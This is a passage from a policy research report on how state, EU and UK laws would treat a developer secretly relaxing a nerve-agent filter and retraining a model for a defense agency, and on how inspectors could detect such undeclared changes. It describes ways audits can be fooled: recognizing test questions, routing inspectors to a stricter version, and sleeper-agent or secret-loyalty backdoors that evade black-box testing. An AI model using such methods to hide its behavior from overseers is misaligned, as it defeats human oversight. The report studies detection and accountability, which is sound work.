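Under SB 53, a developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, modification or copying. The third party doesn't have to be a member of the public, so delivering a version to a defense agency counts. SB 53 is broader here than Anthropic's policy, which focuses on "publicly deployed" models. Providing a model mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deployment, so the copies that government testers receive are not covered.

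Under California law, a developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The Legislature didn't define "substantially modified", but a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must explain in its published safety framework how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to require a report.

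This approach spares developers from writing a report for every small update, but it also lets them choose which changes require one. A developer could count only gains in capability, as the companies' own frameworks mostly do. It would then not have to report the September version, which refuses less but has no new capabilities. Another developer could count any retraining that weakens refusals on dangerous subjects, and would have to report the same change.

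The March filter change probably doesn't require a report under either test. SB 53 defines an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system", and a lawyer could argue that this includes the model's filters. But the only modifications the law names are fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications", in a passage about adding up computing power, and relaxing a filter uses almost no computing power. A court would more likely treat the filter as separate from the model.

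An overseer would learn little about the September version even from a full report. The report must include the release date, the supported languages, the intended uses and any "generally applicable" restrictions on use. A restriction that the developer waived for one customer isn't generally applicable. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of any outside evaluators. They don't have to give a refusal rate or name the customer.

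The law's definition of catastrophic risk narrows the assessments further. It covers foreseeable risks of a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, for example by helping someone make a chemical weapon. It excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", so the developer could leave the agency's lawful operations out of its assessment. The developer would still have to consider what might happen if a thief stole the retrained weights or an agency employee used them to plan a poisoning.

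Two other duties could apply to the filter. A large developer must follow its own safety framework, and it must not make materially false or misleading statements about how it does so. If the developer promised in its framework to run the nerve agent filter for every customer, the March change breaks that promise, and California's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. If the developer first rewrote the framework to exempt government customers, it would have to publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days.

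A careful developer can avoid this problem by writing a flexible framework. Anthropic's policy already allows exemptions from its classifiers for trusted users, so exempting an agency may be consistent with it. A developer's framework also might not mention a filter on ordinary explosives, because the law's weapons category covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Such incidents include "unauthorized" modification of a model's weights that leads to death or injury. Like the wording of Senator Gillibrand's bill, this does not cover a change that the customer requested and the developer approved.

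### Secrets under SB 53

A developer may redact parts of a report to protect national security, trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, or to comply with another law. It must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the redacted text for five years. If the September version had improved in a language whose name would reveal the agency's interests, the developer could redact the name but would normally have to disclose that it had redacted something.

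SB 53 doesn't give anyone a right to routinely inspect the retained text. The attorney general could presumably demand it in a lawsuit but would first need a reason to sue. The text is therefore more useful for investigating an accident than for finding an undisclosed modification.

SB 53 also doesn't apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and the developer. If the contract for the September version forbids the developer to publish anything about it, the agency and the developer have in effect exempted themselves from the duty to publish, and they don't have to tell California that they are relying on the exemption. GSA's March draft clause, which would have made government-specific versions confidential, could have created the same conflict in many contracts at once.

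The word "strictly" suggests that the exemption applies only when the developer can't obey both the contract and the law, so a contract that doesn't mention publication would leave the duty in place. The exemption also covers only contracts with the federal government itself. Anthropic sometimes delivers its models to a main contractor instead, and a secrecy clause in its agreement with that contractor doesn't seem to qualify. A court might still read the exemption more broadly if the contractor was passing on the agency's demand for secrecy.

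### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the final version of the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Much of the text of the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) matches California's law. It has the same definition of deployment, the same undefined phrase "substantially modified", and the same rules on redaction. It also excludes lawful federal activity from catastrophic risk. New York's law would therefore treat the filter change and the retraining mostly as California's does.

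But New York's law covers only models that are "developed, deployed, or operating" at least partly in the state. Suppose the developer retrained the weights in California and the agency runs them in Virginia. New York's law may not cover the September version if it is a separate model, but it may well apply if that version is a modification of the public model, which New Yorkers use every day. The developer would then have an interest in calling it a separate model in New York, even if it had told California that the changes were too small to report.

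New York's law doesn't include California's exemption for federal contracts. A developer that had promised an agency confidentiality would need some other reason, such as national security, to withhold all or part of a report. New York's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

The law also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services. The office may add "reporting or publication requirements" that promote safety and transparency. It could use this power, with no new statute, to define what counts as a substantial modification or to make developers confidentially report versions with weaker safeguards. Without such a rule, the office won't learn much about government versions from the disclosure statements that large developers must file, because those mainly list owners, addresses and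 contacts.

### Illinois and its auditors

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has the same basic test for transparency reports and no exemption for federal contracts. It takes effect in January 2027, but lawyers disagree about when some of its duties begin. *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which the law firm McDermott wrote before the governor signed the bill, puts the start of transparency reporting in January 2028. The law firm Wilson Sonsini lists only the safety framework and audit provisions as starting then.

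The text seems to support Wilson Sonsini's reading, because the section on transparency reports has no later start date. During 2027, Illinois may require a developer to report on a substantially modified model before it requires the developer to publish a framework explaining what "substantially modified" means. However, most large developers will already have explained the term for California.

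From 2028, large developers must also hire an independent auditor every year to check that they are following the law's rules on frameworks and transparency reports. Developers must give the auditor all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted copies of anything they published with redactions. An auditor could ask why the developer decided that the September retraining wasn't substantial, and read the internal memo that explained the decision. This is the best opportunity the three state laws give an outsider to question that judgment.

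The developer may impose strict conditions on the audit, such as banning notes or requiring the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises. These conditions would suit trade secrets, but if the agency had classified the September test results, an auditor without a federal security clearance couldn't see them, and Illinois can't grant that clearance. The auditor could still describe in the report what information the audit covered, so a reader might notice that the government version was missing.

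Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can ask for access to the report, but the developer may redact their copies too. A private auditor could know more about the September version than the officials who enforce the law. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. The Illinois General Assembly tried to limit this conflict of interest by banning financial interests between the two and payments that depend on the audit's result.

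### Federal secrecy and preemption

A developer may have to keep information secret for a federal agency because it is classified or because a contract makes it confidential. Revealing classified information can be a crime. All three state laws let developers redact reports to protect national security or comply with federal law, so a developer could comply with both state and federal law.

A confidentiality clause in a federal contract is different because it isn't itself a federal law. In California, the clause prevails if it strictly conflicts with the state's AI law. In New York or Illinois, the developer might have to argue that the U.S. Constitution, which makes federal law supreme, also protects the federal government's contract from state interference.

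The developer would have some precedent for this in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), where the Supreme Court limited state lawsuits against military contractors over designs the government had approved. But that case concerned damages for a helicopter's design. A state that asks only for a redacted report interferes much less with the military's choice of equipment, so a court might not extend the ruling to that request.

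Congress could settle the question by preempting the state laws, that is, replacing or blocking them with federal law, but it hadn't done so by late November 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the administration's attempts so far, including a policy statement that the Federal Trade Commission proposed in July and a December 2025 executive order that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

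According to *The Coming AI Preemption War*, an analysis by the law firm Manatt, an executive order can't override a state law by itself. Manatt expects the task force to argue that some state AI laws violate the First Amendment by forcing companies to speak, and it names California's law as a possible target. If a court accepted that argument against SB 53's transparency reports, New York's and Illinois's nearly identical reports would be vulnerable too. California's attorney general would then find it harder to enforce even the modest duties that apply to government versions.

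Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) introduced the FRONTIER Act, the leading House bill, in July 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the bill, as introduced, would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The word "new" might protect existing state laws, but the bill would probably stop New York's office from requiring reports on government versions.

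In November, Trahan proposed changing the bill so that state laws more protective than the federal one would remain in force. Her office hadn't released the full text by the end of the month. Under her proposal, a state could probably still adopt a stricter rule on modified versions, although federal agencies might object if the state applied it to their suppliers.

The bill would also let a cabinet secretary restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Congress would receive each order, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). An agency's request to loosen a model's safeguards wouldn't produce such an order, so this provision wouldn't inform Congress of the request.

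### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems sold or used "with or without modification exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. This exclusion applies whether a public body or a private company does the work. If the customer were a European defense ministry, both the relaxed filter and the retrained version would appear to fall within the exclusion.

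Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* reproduces the EU's reasons for excluding military and national security AI from its AI Act. The EU's treaties leave national security to its member states, and the recital calls public international law "the more appropriate legal framework" for military AI. International law restricts how armies fight, but it has no general rule requiring suppliers to disclose changes to a model. Any duty to tell the ministry's overseers about those changes would have to come from national law or the contract.

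The word "exclusively" keeps many shared products within the Act. If the developer sells the same version to the defence ministry and hospitals, it must meet the Act's requirements for the civilian market, although the ministry's military use remains outside the Act. Modulos, a company that sells compliance software, interprets the exclusion the same way in *AI governance for defense across military, dual-use and civilian AI*. A developer can therefore move a military version outside the Act by separating it from the civilian one. In the test case, the Act would still cover the public model but probably not the changes made for the ministry.

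It is less certain whether the military exclusion covers the Act's separate duties on general-purpose models, because those duties apply to the model, while the exclusion refers to AI "systems", the finished products that people build with models. The duties have applied since August 2025. Developers must keep technical documentation and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

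Read literally, the exclusion might not cover the retrained weights, in which case the AI Office could ask the developer for documentation about them. The developer would have a strong argument against this, because the same article protects member states' powers over national security, and regulating a defence ministry's private copy could interfere with them. The AI Office has a stronger case for requesting documentation about the public model that the developer started from. That documentation could help a reviewer understand the September version, but it wouldn't describe the later training.

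Police use is harder to classify. An agency might use the same model to look for foreign spies, which is national security work, and for an ordinary criminal gang, which is usually public security work. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* argues that the difficulty of separating the two, along with other laws that still apply, might limit the exception's effect. A supplier that wanted to rely on the exception would need to know what the agency was using the model for, and suppliers often can't see that.

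The Act treats an AI system as high-risk if police use it for certain sensitive tasks, such as assessing the reliability of evidence. The supplier must assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and do so again after a substantial modification. Relaxing a filter could count as a substantial modification if the original assessment didn't anticipate the change and it affected compliance. This is one of the few rules that could apply to a filter change as well as to retraining, but it wouldn't require testing of changes to a purely military version. Modulos reports that the duties for these police uses apply from December 2, 2027.

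The Act also requires suppliers to register most high-risk systems in an EU database. Entries for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go in "a secure non-public section", according to SpringLex (2024), an unofficial copy of the Act. Only the Commission and certain national authorities can read them. These entries identify the supplier and the system's purpose but omit the description of inputs and operating logic required in other entries. A regulator could learn from the register that a police version exists, but probably not which filter the supplier had relaxed. Still, the register shows that the EU was willing to make suppliers disclose sensitive products to officials but not to the public.

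### Britain's transparency record

Britain has no equivalent law for AI developers. Its main public record of government AI comes from the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, under which public bodies describe which algorithms they use and why. The government made the standard mandatory for central departments through policy, not an Act of Parliament, so a department that fails to publish a record doesn't face a statutory fine.

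The standard covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly. A chatbot that helps veterans claim pensions would need a record, but a model that helps Ministry of Defence medics or intelligence analysts might not, because its effect on the British public is indirect. Even if the standard covered the model, the ministry could withhold information for national security or defence reasons, much as it can refuse a freedom of information request.

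When a tool does need a record, the department names the supplier, identifies the model and its version, and explains how it maintains the tool and who checks the output. If a department used a retrained model to help decide benefit claims, a reader might learn from the record that it wasn't the ordinary commercial version. A reader would be more likely to miss a relaxed filter, because the version name could stay the same. The department is responsible for the record, so if a supplier changed the model without telling the department, the record would be wrong and no one there would know.

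### The test case under each law

The table assumes the version goes only to a defense agency, except where noted. The New York and Illinois laws take effect in January 2027.

| Law or policy | Does it cover the relaxed filter? | Does it cover the retrained weights? | Who would learn of the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Probably not, unless the change breaks the developer's own safety framework | Only if the developer's framework treats the change as substantial; a federal contract can override the duty | The public, through a report that may have redactions |
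| New York's RAISE Act | Probably not, with the same exception | Same test, but the model must have a link to New York; no exemption for federal contracts | The public; the state office could add further reporting rules |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Probably not, with the same exception once frameworks become mandatory in 2028 | Same test; no exemption for federal contracts | The public; from 2028, also an auditor, who may see more |
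| EU AI Act, version used only for defense | No | Probably not, although the duties on general-purpose models leave some doubt | Nobody under the Act, unless those duties apply |
| EU AI Act, version that police use for high-risk tasks | Possibly, from December 2027 | Possibly, from December 2027 | The Commission and national authorities may learn that the system exists, but not necessarily what changed |
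| Britain's transparency standard | Probably not | Probably not | Nobody, unless the tool affects the public and no exemption applies |

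## How could an inspector detect an undeclared change?

An inspector can test how a model behaves or check which files and settings the agency is running. Behavioral tests can reveal that a model refuses less than before, but only on the subjects the inspector thinks to test. Checking the files and settings can reveal changes those tests miss, but not whether the changes matter.

Suppose nobody declared that the developer had relaxed its nerve agent filter for a defense agency in March or that it had retrained the agency's model in September. In October, a cleared reviewer arrives with an account on the agency's classified system and permission to see some of its records.

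### Counting refusals

An inspector could send the same requests to the public model and the agency's version and count how many each refuses. The counts will probably differ a little by chance, so the inspector needs to send enough requests to tell whether a difference is real.

Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist (the 5% significance level) and aim for an 80% chance of finding one that does (80% power). If the two versions refuse shares p₁ and p₂ of requests, the reviewer needs to send each version about this many:

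n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

An inspector needs about 73 requests per version to tell a 20% refusal rate from a 5% rate, but about 6,000 to tell 20% from 18%. This is mainly because the second gap is 7.5 times smaller, and the number of requests needed grows with the inverse square of the gap. One person could read the 146 answers from the first test in a day or two, but would need software to grade the 12,000 from the second.

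These figures assume independent requests, whereas seventy-three rewordings of one question mostly show how the models respond to that question. The reviewer also has to decide beforehand whether a vague answer counts as a refusal, because FitzGerald and colleagues found that some models deflect military questions without openly declining them.

The choice of requests matters more than their number. Suppose that 1% of the reviewer's requests concern nerve agents, and that the relaxed filter cuts refusals on those from 90% to 10%. If the public model refuses 20% of the whole set, the agency's version refuses 19.2%, and the reviewer would need nearly 39,000 requests per version to detect the difference. If every request concerned nerve agents, about ten per version would be enough. To choose the requests, the reviewer therefore needs to know what the agency does and which subjects its staff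 have complained about.

The public model may also be the wrong baseline. Anthropic openly trained Claude Gov to refuse less, so finding that it refuses less than the public Claude would not by itself indicate an undeclared change. To find one, the reviewer has to compare the running model with the last version the supplier declared, so someone must have kept a copy.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), a study of model substitution, considers providers that cheat by recognizing test questions and treating them differently, or by randomly mixing answers from two models. On an isolated network, the provider can't see the inspector's requests, but the agency's administrators can, and they could connect the inspector's account to a stricter version of the model. Testing through an analyst's ordinary account would be safer.

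The supplier shouldn't see the test questions in advance. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) shows that a model can pass even a cryptographically protected audit and then misbehave in use if the test data aren't independent of the model and its training data.

### Noticing that something changed

Researchers have developed inexpensive ways to detect undeclared changes to a commercial service's model. The problem seems to be common. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites earlier work in which a third of the tested services offering Meta's Llama models deviated from the reference weights.

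One method is to track the probabilities a model calculates before it chooses each token (a word or piece of a word). Some services return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the letter "x" to 189 services every hour for more than four months and compared the average values from one day to the next. They found 37 probable changes at seven of the ten providers. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of further training. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

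The researchers couldn't confirm what had happened in those 37 cases. Two of the providers they contacted declined to give details, and two didn't reply. New hardware or software can also shift the probabilities, so an alarm from this test justifies an investigation but doesn't prove that there is a new model.

Many services don't return probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for those services that looks for prompts on which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied. With the model's randomness turned down as far as possible, most prompts produce the same first token on every attempt, and a small change to the weights won't alter it. On a tied prompt, the first token varies between attempts, and even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie.

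The team monitored 53 services for 23 days, using up to five such prompts and sending each one three times a day. It found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the hosting company Together AI, which had replaced one Mistral model with another. In laboratory tests, the method scored 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The next-best method that used only text scored 0.61 at a similar cost.

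Either test would probably have detected the September retraining if the reviewer had results from before it. They would not have detected the March change, because the letter "x" would not trigger a nerve agent filter.

Legitimate differences in setup can also cause false alarms, since two hosts may run the same weights with different instructions or a different amount of randomness. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test that allows for such differences and looks for individual answers that the claimed model would be very unlikely to write. The company tried it on a harder case, where a provider secretly sends 10% of requests to another model.

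With 200 requests, the test caught the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 setups, and it wrongly flagged any of 26 honest services at most 7% of the time. But in one setup, where the substitute was an earlier release of the same model, the test never caught it, even with 400 requests. The test also requires a copy of the claimed model's weights, which an outsider can't get for Claude or GPT-6 but a cleared reviewer might.

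### Fingerprints and change logs

A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a short string that a computer calculates from a file. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same fingerprint. When the agency approves a version, the supplier can record the fingerprints of that version's weights, instructions and filter settings in a dated log. The reviewer later recalculates the fingerprints from the files on the running system and compares them with the log.

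If the fingerprints match, the files are identical to the ones in the log. In the example, the filter settings would have stopped matching in March and the weights in September. The reviewer wouldn't need to guess which subjects to test, and the log wouldn't have to contain any of the agency's requests.

A match verifies only the logged components. A contractor might still have added a second filter, connected a new database or written extra instructions. The system might also send some requests to a different model, as the public Claude Fable 5 does. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, even professional testers couldn't easily tell which model they were getting. The log therefore has to cover the software that routes requests and the weights of every model it can route them to.

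A match also doesn't show that the approved version was good, and it applies only to the moment of the check. An administrator could load the approved files for the reviewer's visit and switch back afterward. Systems can also change during a study for innocent reasons, as Facebook's algorithm did during 2020 research on polarization, according to *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026). Repeated, unannounced checks would help detect both kinds of change.

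A fingerprint in the log can reveal a simple setting. If a filter can only be on or off, anyone who sees the log can fingerprint both options and see which one matches. The supplier can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before fingerprinting it and giving that number only to the reviewer. Someone other than the people who change the model should also keep a copy of the log, so that nobody can rewrite an old entry unnoticed.

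A mismatch isn't proof of tampering. Agencies may compress a model's weights so that it runs on smaller machines, and *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) finds that compressing the same model on different computers can produce different files even without tampering. These differences tend to be tiny. In one common format, deliberately altering a compressed weight moved it about 20 times further than they did. A reviewer with both files could often distinguish tampering from a harmless difference, but it would be easier to log the compressed file when it is made.

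A good log would also show when an old test result no longer applies to the deployed model. For example, *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) reports that after October 8, 2026, the name "gemini-3.7-flash" no longer returned the model that earlier audits had tested, and the answers gave no sign of the change. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) describes a worse case from late 2025, when regulators were investigating xAI's Grok. Nobody could definitively distinguish the version that had produced the harmful outputs from the one xAI deployed to fix them.

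### Evidence from secure hardware

A reviewer who reads fingerprints off an agency's computer has to trust that computer to report them correctly. Some chips reduce this problem with a trusted execution environment, a sealed area whose memory the rest of the machine can't read. The chip computes a fingerprint of the software loaded there and signs it with a secret key that never leaves the hardware. The reviewer checks the signature using the manufacturer's public key. This process is called remote attestation.

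Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built an audit system this way. The developer loads encrypted weights into the sealed area, and the auditor loads encrypted test questions. Neither can see the other's material. The hardware runs the test and signs a record containing the fingerprints of the model, the test and the result. This record goes into a public log. A user can later ask for a signed answer and check that it came from the tested model.

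This arrangement could suit classified work because an agency could test a supplier's model without revealing its questions. The log would have to stay on the classified network too.

The prototype ran a small, compressed Llama model at 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics processor. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of 12 cents. Schnabl and colleagues attribute most of the gap to their hardware, which couldn't use graphics processors, and think a production version might cost about five times as much as normal use.

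Reviewers also have to trust the chip's manufacturer. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a May meeting co-hosted by the research group FAR.AI, reports that these chips offer limited protection against skilled physical attacks and aren't yet practical for running the largest models at scale. Physical attacks are a particular concern here because the agency being inspected keeps the machines in its own building.

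### Proof that a model gave an answer

A cryptographic proof of inference lets an inspector check, without relying on trusted hardware, that an answer came from a particular set of weights. The supplier first publishes a fingerprint of the weights. For each answer, it turns the model's calculations into a huge set of equations and produces a proof that they all hold. Anyone with the fingerprint, the question and the answer can check the proof. If the calculations were wrong or used other weights, the check would almost certainly fail. In a zero-knowledge proof, the checker learns nothing about the weights.

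Anthropic released a prototype called FlashProve in November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), it worked on a version of Meta's 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick. A proof for a 1,024-token request was about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor could check it in about 17 seconds. Producing proofs took 72 to 94 times as much graphics processor time as running the model normally. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that this is a large improvement on VerInf, an earlier system that needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model.

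FlashProve isn't ready for an agency to use. It handles only 1,024 tokens at a time, about two pages of text, and its proofs cover a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers and always picks the most likely token. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the researchers scored 192 replies from the model running normally, and none matched that version at every token. An agency would have to switch to the whole-number version or accept a looser check that could let some altered answers through.

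Another system, Sable, produces proofs that cover a whole reply, including any random choices the model makes. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) puts the computing time at 41 to 50 times normal and the cost at 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. But each proof reveals a little about the weights, and about 20,000 of them would expose a secret model, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes checking only a sample of the calculations, which gives a weaker guarantee for any single answer but is much faster. On a 7-billion-parameter model, recording the calculations took about 6 milliseconds, while a full proof with an older system took 388 seconds.

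These proofs cover the model but not the filters around it, so the agency's system could have produced valid proofs all summer while its nerve agent filter was relaxed. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) aims to cover hidden instructions as well, but proving a run of a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds.

A reviewer with a trusted copy of the weights can rerun the calculation instead of using a cryptographic proof. The agency would save some requests and answers, along with the random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. *DiFR* (2025) shows that comparing the saved answer with a rerun can distinguish a heavily compressed model from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Rerunning takes much less computation than a cryptographic proof and may be more practical for a reviewer cleared to handle the weights.

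### Behavior that rarely appears

The sleeper agent experiments produced models that misbehaved only when a particular cue appeared. If one in a million ordinary requests contains such a cue, a random sample of 10,000 requests has about a 1% chance of including one, so a comparison based on that sample would almost certainly miss the behavior.

For *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an older open model, to encourage extreme acts that would help one politician, but only when the user already held certain views. The behavior appeared in about 70% of conversations designed to bring it out, while answers to ordinary requests barely changed.

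Auditors using five standard questioning methods never found the behavior unless they knew which politician the model favored. Telling them which views activated the behavior didn't help. Even when they knew the politician, the highest success rate for any method on any of the three models was 17% of attempts.

Fingerprints would expose such a change if somebody made it after the agency approved the model. If the behavior was already in the approved version, the fingerprints would still match, and the reviewer would need access to the weights or the training records. Lamerton and Roger found that another AI model could pick out suspicious training examples even when they made up about 3% of the data, though it flagged more innocent examples as that share fell.

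A reviewer with access to the weights can also retrain a copy slightly and check whether hidden behavior appears. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that this can work even when the reviewer doesn't know what triggers the behavior, though so far only in controlled settings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that a related method revealed signs of censorship in some released models. According to the paper, the method can't establish whether anyone put the behavior there deliberately.

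### Access on a classified network

Anyone with an account can run most behavioral tests on a public service, but on a classified network the agency has to admit the reviewer, approve any testing software and let it run alongside real work. The supplier often can't arrange this because it may not have access to the system.

Comparing the deployed model with the public one is also awkward because the reviewer can't send classified questions to the public model. Either a reference copy has to run on the classified network, or the reviewer has to ask the public model unclassified questions outside that network and bring the answers in.

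Some evidence has to be collected before the inspection starts. An inspector can write new test questions at any time, but can't recover old filter settings if nobody recorded them. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes capturing evidence during each run of a model and repeating the calculations on several different kinds of machine. That would be demanding for an agency, but saving fingerprints at each change would require little more than a script and secure storage.

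If the agency will grant only limited access, the reviewer should probably ask for an ordinary user account and permission to fingerprint the running files. In the example, the fingerprints would reveal both changes if someone had logged those of the original files. The reviewer could then use the account to ask the model a few dozen well-chosen questions, which would show what the changes did.

| Method | What it could reveal in the example | What the reviewer needs on the classified network |
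|---|---|---|
| Comparing refusals | Fewer refusals on the subjects tested | A user account and a copy of the last declared version, or its earlier answers |
| Tracking probabilities or tied prompts | The September retraining, but not the relaxed filter | Permission to send automated requests regularly, with results from before the change |
| Fingerprints | Both changes, if the log covers weights and filter settings | Permission to read files on the running machines, and a protected log |
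| Secure hardware | Which weights and software the chip loaded | Suitable chips already in use, and the manufacturer's public key |
| Cryptographic proofs | Whether the logged weights produced an answer | Proofs from whoever runs the model, which needs far more computing power than usual |
| Repeating the calculation | Whether an answer fits the declared weights | Saved requests, answers and random seeds, a trusted copy of the weights and computers to run it |
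| Examining weights and training data | Possible hidden behavior, including in the approved version | A copy of the weights and computers to retrain it; the training records may be at the developer's offices |

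## What disclosure duties would suit secret customers?

A secret customer can tell a few people with security clearances about each change its suppliers make soon after it happens, even when it can't publish the change. Of the duties that researchers and lawyers have proposed, a short notice to Congress whenever someone relaxes an important safeguard would probably fill the largest gap in oversight with the least burden. This duty would need the support of a protected log and legal protection for the engineers who know when a notice is missing.

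Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, wants Congress to adapt the reporting rules it already has for covert action and cyber operations to cover AI. In *The Double Black Box*, a Just Security piece summarizing her book on secrecy and AI, she argues that classification already hides much of what security agencies do, and that AI adds a second layer because even the officials using a model often can't explain its answers.

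In their report on AI-enabled coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe the danger of secret loyalties, and they mainly want to stop a small group from getting sole control of a powerful model. They recommend published behavior rules, audits for hidden loyalties and security measures that bind a developer's own executives. O'Keefe and colleagues propose law-following AI and think the case for legally requiring it is strongest when AI agents do government work.

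Most of these authors leave deadlines and penalties open. The table suggests some.

| Duty | Trigger | What to report, and to whom | How soon | After a breach | Failure it would have caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published behavior rules | A developer offers a government version | Which public rules apply to that version, to the public | At release | A state attorney general could treat a false statement as deception | Doubt over which parts of Anthropic's constitution apply to Claude Gov |
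| Classified register | Delivery of a version that differs from the public one, or a later change to it | The change, tests, approvers and file fingerprints, to the agency's inspector general | Before use, or within 48 hours in an emergency | The agency stops using the version until it is on the register | Doubt over whether OpenAI delivered a Mission Model |
| Notice to committees | Someone relaxes a safeguard on a listed subject, reduces monitoring or retrains a model to refuse less | A one-page notice, to the committees that oversee the agency | Within seven days of the change | The old setting returns, and the inspector general investigates | The explosives filter relaxed at a combatant command |
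| Audit by cleared reviewers | Every year, plus unannounced visits | Whether the running files match the register, to the committees and the agency's head | Within 60 days of a visit | The agency fixes the problem within 90 days or explains the delay to the committees | A retrained model that nobody declared |
| Sign-off inside the developer | Any change made for one government customer | A written request and test results, to two approvers, one from the safety staff | Before the change | The developer reverses the change and tells its board and the agency | An engineer changing a filter without the safety staff's knowledge |
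| Contract ban on secret exceptions | Any exception to the usage policy or safeguards | A written amendment with an end date, to the register | Before it takes effect | The exception is void, and the supplier may lose future contracts | An exception granted by phone |
| Protected reporting by staff | An employee reasonably believes that a change is dangerous or undeclared | What the employee saw, to an inspector general or committee | At any time | Reinstatement, back pay and legal costs | A change that the agency and the supplier's managers both want to hide |

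### Public rules and a secret register

A developer could publish the behavior rules for its government versions without naming a customer, but it would be hard to get it to write meaningful rules. Deeks calls for "radical transparency" about why the military uses AI and how it tests its systems. Patel (2025), in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, warns that such explanations could be boilerplate, and she isn't optimistic, given the agencies' preference for secrecy.

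A rule is useful if a tester could catch the model breaking it. A tester could check the rule "The model will refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, whoever gives the order," but a promise of "appropriate safeguards" is too vague to test. Disclosing the first rule would also reveal no secrets, since no agency has a lawful plan that it would expose.

Patel suggested building the register on a national security memorandum from October 2024, which told agencies to make yearly inventories of AI systems with a high impact on rights and safety. She wanted agencies to declassify parts of the inventories or publish summaries. Toh and Ayoub also wanted links to the purchasing records and an account of how each agency had managed the risks. But President Trump replaced the memorandum in June 2026 with one that directs military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, according to *June 2026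 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). A register would be more likely to last if Congress required it by law.

A yearly list of systems would also go out of date as soon as a supplier relaxed a filter, so the register needs an entry for each version and each later change.

The agencies might also find such a register useful. Trevor Tiedeman of the Pentagon told The Intercept that there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing" between the released OpenAI papers and the signed agreement. With a register, he could have looked up whether OpenAI had delivered a Mission Model and what it was like, even while lawyers were searching for the right contract.

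One objection to a register of relaxed filters is that it would show foreign spies which agency's password to steal to reach a model that answers questions about nerve agents. This objection is weaker if the register covers only one agency, because that agency already holds the information on its own classified network, and entries can leave out missions and prompts. It is much stronger against a single register for the whole government, which would gather secrets that are now scattered. Each inspector general could instead keep the full entries, and a central office could hold only the totals.

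### Telling the committees

Deeks mainly proposes a framework statute, a law that would set standing rules for high-risk national security AI, much as an existing law does for covert action. If Congress can't agree on that, she wants it to at least require reports. She points to several precedents, including the reports presidents must send within 48 hours of committing troops to hostilities.

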